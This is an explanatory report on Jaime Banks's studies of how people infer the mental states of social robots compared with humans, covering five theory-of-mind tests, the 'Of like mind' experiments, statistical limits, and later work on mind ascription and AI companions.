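# Jaime Banks's "Of like mind" study: how people infer the mental states of robots and humans

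## The five theory-of-mind tests and Banks's first study of them with robots

"Of like mind: The (mostly) similar mentalizing of robots and humans", published in the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, examines how people work out what a robot believes, wants, intends or feels, and whether they do so in the same way as with a human being. It does not address whether robots have minds. The robots are social robots, meaning physical robots that simulate social behaviour such as talking, looking and showing emotion. The study grew out of an earlier one by Banks, and both use five tests that psychologists first wrote for human characters.

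Jaime Banks is a communication scientist at Syracuse University's School of Information Studies. According to the university's *The Rise of AI Companionship*, she was studying video gamers and their avatars in 2017 when she saw her own face cross the visual field of a NASA humanoid robot at a conference. She began to wonder whether other people saw minds in machines, as she just had.

### Terms

Theory of mind is the system of inferences by which people ascribe mental states to themselves and others and predict behaviour from them. According to the short history in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), systematic research on it began with primates, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and then moved on to children. Mentalizing is using that system to infer what a particular agent believes, wants, intends or feels. For example,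 a passer-by mentalizes when she sees a man patting his pockets outside a locked door and supposes he thinks he has lost his keys. *The robotic mentalist* contrasts mentalizing, which takes behaviour as shaped by beliefs and desires, with treating behaviour as a predetermined output for a given input. An onlooker can mentalize about a robot even though an engineer may know that its behaviour is exactly such an output.

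Banks studies how people infer the mental states of robots. Roboticists often use "theory of mind" to mean instead a robot's ability to infer what its user thinks, which they have tried to build into machines since a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati.

Two other terms concern the mind as a whole. Mind perception is judging which mental capacities an agent has, such as planning or feeling pain. Mind ascription is saying explicitly, when asked, that the agent has a mind. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish them because they regard mind perception as mainly perceptual and mind ascription as a decision about what kind of thing the agent is. They measure mind ascription with a single yes-or-no item, in which participants judge from what they saw and heard of the robot whether it has "a mind".

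An implicit sign of mentalizing is an answer that refers to or depends on an agent's mental state when nobody has asked whether the agent has a mind. If someone explains that a robot reached for a cup "because it wanted to help", the researcher can infer mentalizing because the explanation attributes a desire to the robot.

Psychologists also use the word "implicit" for a different kind of measurement. In *Measuring Mindreading*, a review of theory-of-mind tests for adults, Turner and Felisberti (2017) reserve it for indirect measures such as eye gaze, and call tasks explicit if they require deliberate reasoning about mental states. By that definition, most of Banks's five tests would be explicit. The eye-movement tasks record where people look in anticipation of what a character with a mistaken belief will do. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports a large preregistered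 attempt to repeat four influential tasks of this type with their original materials. Only one replicated reliably, and even that one failed once the researchers removed confounds. Results on the different tasks also did not correlate with one another. These problems don't count against Banks's findings, which rest on what people wrote or chose rather than on where they looked.

### The five tests

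Psychologists developed these tests largely to compare younger children with older ones, or adults who have autism, schizophrenia or a brain injury with adults who don't. The character in the story stays the same for every group. Banks instead tested ordinary participants and varied the character.

The white lie test comes from the Strange Stories, short, naturalistic narratives that Francesca Happé published in 1994. They include jokes, lies and cases where someone doesn't feel as one would expect. In a typical story, a character unwraps a present she did not want and says it is just what she had hoped for, and the reader has to explain why she said so. "She didn't want to hurt his feelings" counts as mentalizing because it refers to what the speaker wants and what the hearer would feel. "She likes the present" misses the lie. Jokes and irony also involve saying something untrue, and only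 the speaker's intention distinguishes them from a white lie. Gholipour (2017), in *New test captures subtle social difficulties in adults with autism*, describes a film version of the stories in which people have to interpret scenes of all three. If the character is a robot, participants can also answer that somebody programmed it to say thank you, which is sensible but attributes the intention to the programmer.

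The behavioural intention task is modelled on a comic-strip test that Yves Sarfati and colleagues published in 1997 in work on schizophrenia. The viewer sees a character partway through an action and has to guess the character's goal to pick the right ending. Banks examined how people explained the behaviour and counted explanations that were mentalistic, meaning that they cited something like a want or a plan. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "stances", which Koban and Banks take up, helps to sort the answers. A person who takes the intentional stance predicts what an agent will do from its own beliefs and aims ("it wants to get the ball"), while a person who takes the design stance predicts it from what the designer built the agent to do ("it is made to pick up balls").

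The test of facial affect inference draws on the work of Simon Baron-Cohen, whose best-known instrument is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. People taking that test look at photographs of the eye region and choose the word that fits best, such as "ashamed" or "suspicious". Banks's coders looked for answers that explained the expression by an emotional state, such as "It is surprised", rather than only describing it, as in "its eyebrows went up". The distinction matters because recognising an expression requires less than attributing a feeling. Turner and Felisberti argue that the Eyes Test itself measures emotion recognition rather than mindreading as such, and note that one can occur without the other. This happens very easily with a robot, just as anyone can see that a drawn smiley is smiling without supposing that it is happy.

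The vocal affect test examines whether listeners can use tone of voice to infer what a speaker means. It derives from The Awareness of Social Inference Test, a clinical test of social perception by Skye McDonald and colleagues (2006). Banks's version used sarcasm, with friendly words spoken in an unfriendly tone. A listener who goes by the words alone takes the remark as sincere. To recognize the sarcasm, the listener must combine words and tone and infer that the speaker intends the opposite of what was said. The test therefore also depends on the speaker, because a listener cannot use tone to detect sarcasm if a robot's voice cannot convey it.

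The false-belief test, the most famous of the five, goes back to a 1983 paper by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. It is based on the idea that someone who understands minds can predict how a person will act on a mistaken belief. If the belief were true, the participant could predict correctly just by knowing the facts.

*Theory of Robot Mind*, a study of children with and without autism, gives a complete procedure with a robot in the leading role. The robot, called Naonao, holds a ball, announces that the ball belongs to it, puts it in a box and says it will come back later to look for it. Then it leaves the room. While it is away the experimenter has the child take the ball out of the box and hide it in a bag. The child now knows something that happened in the robot's absence. Three questions follow:

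- Where is the ball now? (In the bag.)
- Where was the ball before Naonao left the room? (In the box.)
- When Naonao comes back, where will it look for the ball first?

The first two questions are controls, and the last is the test. A child who gets either control wrong has lost track of the story, so the researcher can learn little from their answer to the last question. A child who answers "in the bag" has predicted the robot's behaviour from their own knowledge. The answer that counts as mentalizing is "in the box", because the child has kept track of both where the ball is and where the robot last had it, and has used the second location to predict what the robot will do.

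The false-belief task is a good test of whether people can set their own knowledge aside, but it is less clear how much it reveals about the way they think of the robot. An adult might say "in the box" because the box is the last location stored in the machine's memory. That reasoning follows the same logic as reasoning about a belief, but it doesn't require thinking that the robot has a mind. The opposite answer is also ambiguous, since an adult who imagines that the robot can track the ball by a wireless signal would say "in the bag" and would still be reasoning about what the robot knows. Turner and Felisberti report a more general complaint that people may pass false-belief tasks by simply associating an agent with an object. They also point out that children usually pass the basic version at four or five, so adults score at or near 100%, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If nearly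 everybody passes with both a human character and a robot, the two results will look alike even if the reasoning behind them differs.

### The 2019 study

In *Theory of Mind in Social Robots* (2019), Banks, then at Texas Tech University, gave people all five tests, using three different robots and a human control. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the paper online in September 2019 and in print in May 2020.

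The study's subtitle is "Replication of Five Established Human Tests". Banks took tests long used with human characters and ran them again with robots as the characters. She was not repeating an earlier robot experiment to check its result. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* explains why this was needed. Researchers would like to use humanoid robots in place of human partners in theory-of-mind experiments, but first they need to know whether people attribute mental states to robots at all, and under which conditions.

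Using a robot as the character also changes what a low score means. In the clinic, a person who doesn't mention the character's wishes or feelings has missed something, because the character is human and has them. A robot may have none to mention, so a low score in Banks's study shows that people did not mentalize in that instance, not that they have a deficit.

The three robots differed in how human they looked, and different participants saw different agents. Banks could therefore compare the robots with a human, and the more human-like robots with the less human-like ones. If mentalizing depended on a human appearance, the implicit signs of it should have been most common for the human and become less common as the robots looked less human.

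Banks found that the signs of theory of mind were generally consistent across the human and the variably human-like robots, so long as the social cues were similar and interpretable. This condition matters because it means people's inferences depend more on the cues an agent displays than on what the agent is. People tend to draw the same inference from a robot as from a person when both present the same readable cue.

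None of the participants who saw the least human-like robot detected the sarcasm. Because this group's responses did not vary, Banks could not run a robust test of equality of means, which compares group averages even when the groups have unequal spread. (Welch's test, the common one of this type, weights each group by its size divided by its variance, which was zero here.) The simpler explanation for the result, and the one that fits Banks's proviso, is that the sarcastic tone did not come across. Another possible explanation is that people refuse to credit a very machine-like robot with a sarcastic intention. We cannot tell from this result which is correct, since the robot that looked least human may also have been the hardest to read.

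In two other tests, only about 10 to 20% of the sample gave mentalistic explanations of the agent's intentions or explained the facial expression by an emotional state. Such low rates create the reverse of the ceiling problem when comparing agents. With thirty people in each group, for example, rates of 10% and 20% would be three people and six. That difference could easily be chance, and a real difference of the same size could just as easily go unnoticed. "Consistent" is a fair description of these results, but they would not have exposed a moderate gap between robots and humans.

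The low rates also affected the coding. People gave explanations in their own words, and coders had to decide which ones were mentalistic. Usually, more than one person codes the answers, and a statistic corrects their agreement for chance. Banks reported the plain percentage of agreement for these two measures, arguing that the corrected statistics are "punishing" when the thing coded is rare. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of answers as mentalistic. If they marked at random, they would agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly all of them answers that both left unmarked. If they actually agree on 90%, a corrected score such as Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which looks poor. If each coder had marked half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a score of 0.80. But the plain percentage can make agreement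 on a rare category look better than it is. In the first example, both coders mark the same 5% of answers, and only one of them marks a further 10%. They therefore agree on only a third of the answers that at least one of them marks as mentalistic, which are the answers the study is about.

### Signs of mentalizing without a verdict of mind

Banks also asked participants directly about the agent's mind. The most discussed result of the 2019 study was that people whose test answers relied on the robot's mental states were no more likely than others to say that it had a mind.

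Banks suggests that heuristics and deliberation about a robot's mental status may compete with implicit social-cognitive reactions. A heuristic is a learned mental shortcut that replaces a complicated judgement with an easier one. Banks's later paper *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* describes how a stimulus triggers the shortcut, which then biases the judgement. For example, a robot's round eyes trigger "friendly", and the person concludes that it is safe to approach. The shortcut that matters for mind ascription is the agent-class heuristic, which judges an agent by its kind ("it is only a machine") and not by what it does. On this account, a participant who watches the robot tell a white lie explains it, without much thought, by the robot's wish to be kind. When the participant is then asked whether the robot has a mind, the question draws attention to what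 kind of thing the robot is, the shortcut supplies "machine", and the participant answers no. The participant gives both answers honestly but reaches them through different processes.

Evidence from outside the five tests also supports this. Koban and Banks cite earlier research in which people behaved socially towards computers and immediately afterwards denied that such machines could have minds. They also list criteria people use to tell humans and machines apart, such as origin, naturalness and having a soul, which no machine could meet by showing social skill. They suggest embarrassment as another possible explanation. Someone who realises that they have just treated a rudimentary machine as a social partner has broken a common norm, and may be unwilling to report what they perceived. This matters for interpreting a denial, because the embarrassed participant did perceive a mind of some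 sort, while a participant who follows the heuristic sincerely judges that there is none.

The tests themselves may partly explain the missing association between the implicit signs and mind ascription. Two measures can correlate only if both vary, and some of the implicit signs hardly did. When 80 to 90% of people give no mentalistic explanation, or an entire group misses the sarcasm, there is little variation to correlate with mind ascription. Verbal answers can also be unreliable, because people can tidy them up. *An Implicit, Non-Verbal Measure of Belief Attribution to Robots* (2020) compared verbal and non-verbal measures of the beliefs that people attribute to a robot. In its preliminary results, the two did not always agree, and they diverged more when the robot's belief was harder to infer.

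People mentalize in this way even about very simple objects. Turner and Felisberti describe established tests in which people attribute intentions to moving geometric shapes, and nobody takes this to mean that they believe triangles have minds. Banks later allows that mentalizing may simply be the human default for processing anything that behaves in a suitable way. If so, we would expect similar implicit signs for robots and humans, and only the answer to the direct question needs further explanation.

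## The "Of like mind" study: design, findings and limits

Banks told the radio station KTTZ (2019) that researchers know a good deal about how humans behave with other humans, and wondered whether they should apply that knowledge to robots. Her first study suggested that they could for mentalizing, if the robot gave cues that people could read. "Of like mind", published in 2021, was a harder test of the same idea.

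Banks ran the five tests in two experiments. Participants watched the agent on video in Study 1 and were in the same room with it in Study 2. In each experiment, the agent was a robot with a humanlike face, a robot with a machine-like face, or a human. Banks concluded that people's tendencies to mentalize robots and humans are more alike than different. She also said that nonliteral language, in-person interaction, and reliance on agent-class heuristics such as "it is only a machine" may make people mentalize robots less.

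### The robot and the participants

The robot came from a larger project. WVU Today (2018) reported that Banks would run 11 studies over three years on how people interact in person with a full-size humanoid robot, in support of a US Air Force research programme on trust. Koban and Banks, who later reanalysed data from the robot groups in both experiments, describe the robot as a RoboThespian 4 from the British company Engineered Arts, with lighted white body shells, a female American voice and a head that could show different faces. Banks named it Ray and called it "she", so that participants would not each choose a gender for it.

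Using one robot with two faces improves on the 2019 design, which compared three different robots. When robots differ in body, voice and movement, any of these could explain why people respond to them differently. Here the body and voice stayed the same, so a difference between the two robot groups would suggest that the face caused it. But the design covers a narrower range of robots. Even if people treat the two faces alike, they may respond differently to a robot shaped like a dog or a vacuum cleaner, and Koban and Banks warn that Ray cannot represent the robots now available.

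A hidden operator controlled everything Ray did by choosing from a fixed set of responses, a method known as a Wizard of Oz procedure. This gives every participant nearly the same performance and avoids software failures. But in the copresent study, a person decided when Ray should speak. Participants who felt that Ray was following the conversation were partly responding to the operator's understanding, and a robot running on its own software might not have prompted the same reaction.

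Koban and Banks left out the people who met the human and report figures only for the robot groups. Participants rated the robot on a 20-item scale by the psychologist Bertram Malle, from 1 (strongly disagree that it has a given capacity) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Video | Same room |
| People who met the robot | 125 | 74 |
| Recruitment | University students and crowdsourcing platforms | University students |
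| Mean age | 33.3 | 20.3 |
| Women / men | 64 / 60 (one not given) | 39 / 35 |
| Perceiving and acting, e.g. moving on its own | 5.53 | 5.50 |
| Feeling, e.g. being happy | 2.68 | 3.73 |
| Social and moral judgement, e.g. telling right from wrong | 3.81 | 4.07 |
| Said the robot has a mind | about 30% | 53% |

The 30% in the last row comes from Koban and Banks's regression results and conflicts with their own table, which lists 88 of the 125 video participants, or 70.4%, as answering yes. A logistic regression without predictors has only an intercept, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes. For Study 1 the intercept is −0.87, so the odds are e^−0.87, or about 0.42, and the share of yes answers is 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30%. The same calculation for Study 2 gives 53%, which agrees with the table. Most likely the table swaps the yes and no columns for Study 1.

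With that correction, the people who shared a room with Ray rated its capacity to feel about one point higher than the people who watched it on video, and 23 percentage points more of them said that it had a mind. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance, but they may have nothing to do with copresence, since the video group was on average 13 years older and came partly from crowdsourcing platforms.

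### What lies behind "mostly"

Two of the five tests, the white lie test and the sarcasm test, involve nonliteral language. When a robot says something untrue, the listener may suspect programming or an error, whereas tact or irony would be the obvious explanation for a person. For example, if Ray receives a present she had said she did not want and says she loves it, a participant who expects machines to be literal may conclude that she has lost track of her own preferences.

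The same difficulty could also arise because a synthetic voice carries tone badly, which may be why listeners missed the sarcasm in 2019. The voice could explain a difference between Ray and the human, but not between Ray's two faces, since both used the same voice. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the robot a recording of the human's voice. If listeners still missed the sarcasm, their expectations of robots would be the more likely cause.

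More surprisingly, Banks suggests that copresence may reduce mentalizing. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* criticises theory-of-mind research for relying on screens and written vignettes, which are remote from everyday life, and recommends interactive experiments with humanoid robots. But a live robot has audible motors and stiff movements that a short video can hide, and a participant who has to keep up their side of an exchange has less attention left for the robot's reasons.

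This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the copresent group's higher ratings of Ray on feeling and on having a mind. The two results can both be true, because implicit signs of mentalizing were unrelated to mind ascription in 2019, and a live encounter could lower the first while raising the second. But any comparison between Study 1 and Study 2 also compares older crowdworkers with students. To isolate the effect of copresence, a researcher would have to recruit one group of people and randomly assign them to watch the video or meet Ray in person.

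In the 2019 paper, Banks used the agent-class heuristic only to explain answers to the direct question about mind. In "Of like mind" she allows that it may reduce mentalizing itself. A participant who thinks of the robot as a machine from the start can explain a white lie by its programming, and will then show no sign of mentalizing.

That is a real change from the first study, in which similarity depended on readable cues. Trouble with sarcasm fits this condition, since a flat voice is an unreadable cue. The heuristic conflicts with it, because if people mentalize a robot less when they know it is a robot, then being a robot matters even when its cues are clear.

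Otherwise the two papers largely agree. Banks kept the five tests and the human comparison, replaced the three robots with one, and added the contrast between video and copresence. Both papers found broad similarity between robots and humans, with weaker results when speakers say things they don't mean. This makes it less likely that either result was a quirk of particular robots or a particular sample.

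### Whether a missing difference shows similarity

"More alike than different" is a claim about similarity, while the usual statistical tests are designed to detect differences. A non-significant result from such a test is compatible with no difference, but it may be just as compatible with a large one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 people see a robot and 60 see a human, and that 12 people in the robot group (20%) and 18 in the human group (30%) give a mentalistic explanation. The difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60) + (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 60), or about 0.079, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes a difference of 25 points, which would mean that people mentalize the human far more often than the robot. A researcher could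 not conclude from this result that there is "no difference", because the sample is too small to rule out a large one.

If the true rates were 20% and 30%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 290 people in each group.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim of similarity. They decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, say 10 percentage points in either direction. The results support equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval falls entirely within those limits. In the invented example, the interval runs from about −3 to +23, so the results don't support equivalence. Even if the true rates were identical, with a quarter of people mentalizing the robot and a quarter mentalizing the human, the researcher would need about 320 people per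 group for a good chance of passing the test.

Banks's groups were much smaller than this. Study 2 had 74 people across both robot faces. Suppose half as many, 37, met the human, and exactly a quarter of the people in each condition mentalized. The observed difference would be zero, but its 95% interval would still extend about 17 percentage points in either direction.

Small samples can also suggest differences that don't exist. Five tests in two experiments make at least ten comparisons between agents. If the comparisons were independent and people treated robots and humans identically, the usual 5% threshold would still give a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^10). A difference on only one test therefore calls for caution. The difficulty with nonliteral language is better supported than the effect of copresence, because a similar result had already appeared in 2019.

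The similarity claim could still be right. The experiments are good evidence against a divide in which people mentalize humans but not robots, because that would produce a large gap on most tests, which even groups of this size would usually reveal. But they are weak evidence against a moderate gap, in which people mentalize robots perhaps two-thirds as often as humans. According to Koban and Banks, the data from both experiments are publicly available, so other researchers could combine them and run an equivalence test.

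### Passing a test by reading cues

Larger samples would not settle whether participants attributed mental states to the robots. A participant might pass a test by responding only to a cue in a robot's behaviour. Robots and humans would then get similar scores because they displayed similar cues.

*Submentalizing* (2014) is a sceptical review of experiments in which adults seem to track automatically what other people see, intend and believe. According to the review, general processes such as attention and memory could produce the same behaviour, which it calls "submentalizing". The review deals with fast, automatic responses. Most of Banks's tests ask for an answer in words, and someone who writes that Ray "wanted to be polite" has at least used the language of desire, so the argument does not fully apply to them.

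The facial expression and false-belief tests are the easiest to pass without thinking about anyone's mind, since a participant can match a face to a label or remember where an object was. A listener can also spot sarcasm by noticing that the words and tone don't match. The white lie test is harder to pass this way if the participant has to say why the speaker lied, but even then they could answer "people always say thank you for presents", which is a rule about manners and requires no thought about this speaker's mind.

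The ratings give the objection some support. Participants who saw Ray on video rated Ray's capacity to feel at 2.68 on average, well towards disagreement. If any of them explained Ray's face by surprise or joy while doubting that Ray could feel anything, they were presumably describing what the face expressed. They would use the same words for a human face but also believe that the feeling was there, and a coder who has only the words would score the two answers alike.

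*Social robots as depictions of social agents* offers an account of how people can talk in this way without confusion. People deal with social robots as if they were humans or pets, while knowing that they are machines. The paper proposes that people take the robot as a depiction of a social agent. Similarly, a theatre audience can correctly say that Hamlet wants revenge without thinking that the actor does. On this view, a participant who says that Ray wanted to spare someone's feelings is talking about the character that the machine portrays.

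If that is right, the similarity in Banks's results is less surprising than it looks. The human in the comparison was also playing a prepared part, which included a white lie and a sarcastic remark for the experiment. Participants could interpret both performances equally well, as they would characters in a film. Their answers would show that people apply ordinary theory of mind to a robot's character, but not that they think the robot itself has wishes.

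Koban and Banks's discussion of the "problem of other minds" suggests a reply. Nobody can directly observe the inner states of another agent, human or robot, so every judgement about them starts from behaviour. If relying on cues disqualified answers about the robot, it would also disqualify answers about the human, and theory-of-mind tests would measure nothing in anyone. Banks can also point out that her claim is about the inferences people make, not about whether they believe on reflection that the robot has a mind.

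The reply answers the general complaint that participants used cues, but it works less well against the possibility that they did nothing more than recognise them. *The robotic mentalist* quotes a definition of mentalizing as "meta-representational sense-making", which means that the observer forms an idea of how the other agent represents the world. Matching a raised eyebrow to the word "surprised" does not meet that definition. Someone who has inferred a mental state should be able to use it to make a new prediction. If participants think that Ray lied to protect the giver's feelings, they should also expect her not to throw the unwanted present away in front of the giver, and to stop pretending once the giver has gone. A participant who had only recognised a polite phrase would have no particular reason to expect either.

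## When people say outright that a robot has a mind

In the 2019 study, people who explained a robot's behaviour by its mental states were no more likely than others to say that it had a mind. Something else must lead people to say so, and Koban and Banks examined whether it was what they thought a robot could sense, feel and judge.

### The ability to feel

Koban and Banks reanalysed data from the robot groups in six studies, which included 967 people. Everyone had watched or met the robot Ray, then completed Malle's scale and answered the yes-or-no question about whether Ray had a mind. The scale has four items on sensing and acting, eight on feeling and eight on social-moral capacity. An older model had only two dimensions, agency and experience. Malle split agency into a simpler perceptual part and a social part.

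The last three columns of the table give odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of a yes are multiplied for each extra point on the seven-point scale. Asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| What people saw or did | People | Said yes | Feeling | Sensing and acting | Social-moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests, video | 125 | 29.6% | 2.16* | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Theory-of-mind tests, copresent | 74 | 52.7% | 1.84* | 0.88 | 1.75 |
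| Socializing, tasks and play, copresent | 106 | 47.2% | 2.03* | 1.63 | 0.94 |
| Moral and immoral acts, video | 176 | 38.1% | 1.84* | 1.42 | 0.76 |
| Morally ambiguous acts, students | 76 | 55.3% | 1.41 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Morally ambiguous acts, US panel | 410 | 56.1% | 1.70* | 1.53* | 1.21 |
| All six combined | 967 | 48.1% | 1.76* | 1.40* | 1.08 |

The 29.6% is the corrected figure for the first study, and a second check supports it. Koban and Banks report how often their model correctly classified the people who said yes and the people who said no. In each of the other five studies, the two rates correspond to whole numbers of people only if the "yes" and "no" labels are swapped. Swapping the labels in the first study too gives 88 people who said no.

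Nearly half of all participants said that Ray has a mind, which is hard to reconcile with the older view that people uniformly deny minds to machines.

For each study, Koban and Banks fitted a logistic regression with the three capacities as predictors:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × sensing and acting + b₂ × feeling + b₃ × social-moral

Here p is the probability that a person says yes, and each b is the amount one capacity adds when the other two stay the same. In the US panel, the largest study, the coefficients were −4.46, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.19. If a person rates Ray's ability to feel at 2 and gives the other two capacities average ratings, the model predicts a 38% chance of a yes. If they rate the ability to feel at 5 instead, the chance is 75%.

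Koban and Banks then combined the six studies in a small meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise estimates. For a person with an even chance of saying yes, one extra point on feeling would raise that chance to about 64%. An extra point on sensing and acting would raise it to 58%, and one on social-moral capacity to 52%, which is not distinguishable from no effect. The link with feeling was significant in every study except the one with 76 students, where the model as a whole did no better than one without predictors. The estimate in that study was still in the same direction, and the six estimates differ no more than would be expected by chance.

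Koban and Banks suggest that feeling matters most because people don't expect it from a robot. People already assume that a robot can sense and move, so seeing it do so doesn't change their judgment. The scale may also contribute to the difference. Its four items on sensing and acting were less consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.63 to 0.78) than its eight on feeling (0.89 to 0.96), and less consistent measures usually correlate more weakly with other measures.

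The paper's title, *It feels, therefore it is*, suggests a firmer rule than the data support. The average rating for feeling was below the midpoint of 4 in all six studies. In the US panel, someone who gave the average rating of 3.5 still had a 58% chance of saying yes. Many participants evidently said Ray had a mind without being convinced that it feels anything.

The reanalysis also cannot show which judgement came first. People may quickly sense that a robot has feelings and then reason that it must have a mind. Or they may decide at once that it has a mind, then give it higher ratings for feeling to be consistent. Koban and Banks point out that both explanations fit, because participants completed both measures after seeing the robot. They recommend a two-response procedure, in which people answer once under time pressure and again after reflection.

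Three of the six studies had human groups, but the analysis left them out, so we can't tell whether the ability to feel counts for more with robots than with humans. Including them might not have helped much, since almost everyone would presumably say that a human has a mind, and a regression needs some people to say no.

The model also did not include people's answers to the five theory-of-mind tests. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, cite the reanalysis as evidence that implicit perceptions of feeling, unlike other implicit signs, go together with mind ascription. That reading is generous, because a participant who rates Ray on "feeling happy" is answering a direct question about Ray's mental capacities, and Koban and Banks call the scale moderately direct. They found a link between two kinds of explicit answer, which does not narrow the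 gap between mentalizing and mind ascription found in the 2019 study.

### Do mind, morality and trust go together?

Saying that a robot has a mind might also be part of a broader first impression. In her 2024 conference paper on the "moral mind heuristic", Banks proposed that people who meet a robot for the first time use a shortcut and accept or reject its mind, morality and trustworthiness together. She divided morality into moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, and moral patiency, the capacity to benefit or suffer from what others do.

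In the first of three studies, 422 US residents read a statement that affirmed or denied one of these attributes of a robot, for example that it had "NO AUTHENTIC INTELLIGENCE". They then watched Ray introduce herself and rated four statements: that Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy. All four ratings correlated positively with one another, with coefficients between 0.17 and 0.51. Affirmations raised the ratings and denials lowered them, and which attribute the statement named made no significant difference.

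Banks took this as support for a single combined judgement. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a correlation of 0.17 means that two ratings share only about 3% of their variance. The comparison between attributes also pools affirmations with denials, so any effect specific to the named attribute would largely cancel out. Each rating was highest when the statement affirmed that attribute and lowest when the statement denied it, which suggests there was such an effect. People seem to have formed a generally good or bad impression of Ray while still telling the four qualities apart.

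The second study added the human comparison that the reanalysis lacked. Banks showed 400 people the cover of either a science magazine with headlines about ethical robots or a fashion magazine. They then watched either Ray or a woman who said nearly the same things and copied Ray's style and movements. Among people who had seen the fashion cover, the human averaged 5.68 across the four ratings and Ray averaged 2.83. The science cover narrowed the gap slightly (5.33 versus 2.99), mostly by lowering the human's score. Banks had predicted that the four ratings would be more consistent with one another for the robot, but they were slightly more consistent for the human.

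A gap of almost three points on a seven-point scale is far from "mostly similar". This doesn't contradict "Of like mind", which is about the inferences people make from behaviour, but people distinguish robots from humans very clearly when asked directly about mind, morality, pain and trust.

For the third study, Banks repeated the second in person with 42 students, but the earlier pattern did not reappear. No two of the four ratings of the robot correlated significantly, and the magazine cover had no effect (3.50 with the robot cover, 3.49 without). Banks abandoned the planned analysis. She offers several explanations: most of the students were in information science, the covers were black-and-white printouts, and the hissing of Ray's air-driven "muscles" and Ray's darting eyes unsettled people. She also suggests that viewers may treat a robot on video as a media character but have no similar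 habit for a robot in the same room.

The small sample may be enough to explain the result. If about half of the 42 participants met the robot, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.43 to be significant, and several of the correlations in the first study would have fallen short. The third study therefore gives little reason to think that the heuristic works in person, but it is also only weak evidence that meeting a robot stops it from working. Banks also noticed that a number of people firmly denied that the robot could feel pain but rated its mind or moral agency highly. This pattern is worth testing in a larger sample. If it is real, the link between feeling and mind that Koban and Banks found does not hold for everyone.

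### What an attribution commits a person to

So far, this report has distinguished between treating a robot as if it has a mind and saying that it has one. It is disputed whether either can occur without the other.

Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who study human-robot interaction, distinguish the question of whether people think robots have minds from the question of which mental states people ascribe to them. In their view, people tend to predict and explain a robot's behaviour by its mental states without reflecting on whether those states are real. The owner of a robot lawnmower may say that it wants to avoid the trees. She can predict that it will turn equally well whether or not she thinks a lawnmower can want anything. Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that believing a robot's mental states are real affects how well people predict its behaviour. If they are right, the lack of association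 in the 2019 study is unsurprising, because the tests and the yes-or-no item measured different things.

The case against them depends on what it means to attribute a mental state. Suppose a man says that a robot wants to help. He may be speaking loosely, so his words don't prove that he attributes a wish to it. He could also attribute the wish without saying anything. This suggests that attributing the wish means believing that the robot has it. If so, he can't attribute the wish and stay neutral about whether it exists, because people can't hold a belief figuratively, even though they can speak figuratively.

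On this account, people who say "Ray thinks the ball is in the box" may mean different things. One person literally believes that Ray has a belief. An engineer means that Ray's memory lists the ball's location as the box. A father playing make-believe with his daughter means that Ray thinks so in their story. Someone else has no opinion about robot minds and assumes the belief only to work out where Ray will look, as a mathematician assumes a premise for a proof. All four would pass the false-belief test, but only the first attributes a belief to Ray in the strict sense.

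This disagreement is partly about the word "attribution". Thellman and Ziemke can use it for the working assumption a person makes to predict an agent, and in that sense people plainly do attribute mental states without deciding whether those states are real. The stricter definition also makes attributions harder to study, because a researcher can no longer identify them directly from what a participant says or chooses.

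It shows, however, why people might give similar answers about Ray and the human without having similar ideas of their minds. To find out what those ideas are, a researcher would have to ask people what they meant by "wanted", but the question itself might prompt them to think "it is only a machine".

### Words that signal mind perception

Banks has since turned from robots to AI companions, chat programs that people customize and talk to for company over long periods. Syracuse University reports that she has a three-year grant from the US National Science Foundation to study whether the benefits of such companions depend on users seeing the AI as "someone".

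In one experiment, Banks and Zhixin Li tried to change how much of a mind people thought a companion had before they met it. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs and a museum. Each person read a description of a companion called Jackie, either as having a deep mind and emotion or as a program without either. After a 15-minute chat, those who had read that Jackie had a mind and emotion thought it somewhat more possible to feel in step with Jackie as a companion. People who had already believed that AI can feel also rated this as more possible, while those who had believed that AI can think and plan were more likely to see Jackie as a source of inspiration or self-improvement.

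This comes closer to a causal test than the robot reanalysis, but the descriptions barely changed how people saw Jackie's mind. Ratings of the ability to feel rose by 0.11 points in one group and fell by 0.22 in the other, but the difference was not significant. Banks and Li interpret the differences between the groups cautiously.

All of these ratings depend on what people are willing to tell a researcher about a machine. In *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship*, Banks and Li (2026) studied what people write without being asked. (This Li is Jianghui Li, a different co-author.) They collected discussions of companionship from Reddit forums devoted to AI and examined which words occurred with which topics. Some of the words were already known to signal that a writer sees an agent as able to act or to feel, and others emerged from the posts. Only a small set were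 reasonable markers of mind perception, and some of these were linked to critical discussions of whether a companion is authentic and to philosophical and ethical speculation.

The five tests present everyone with the same scene, and the researcher knows which answers require mentalizing. Forum users instead write about their own companions, sometimes over months of use, and there is no human character for comparison. But the researcher learns what words people choose to describe an agent that matters to them.

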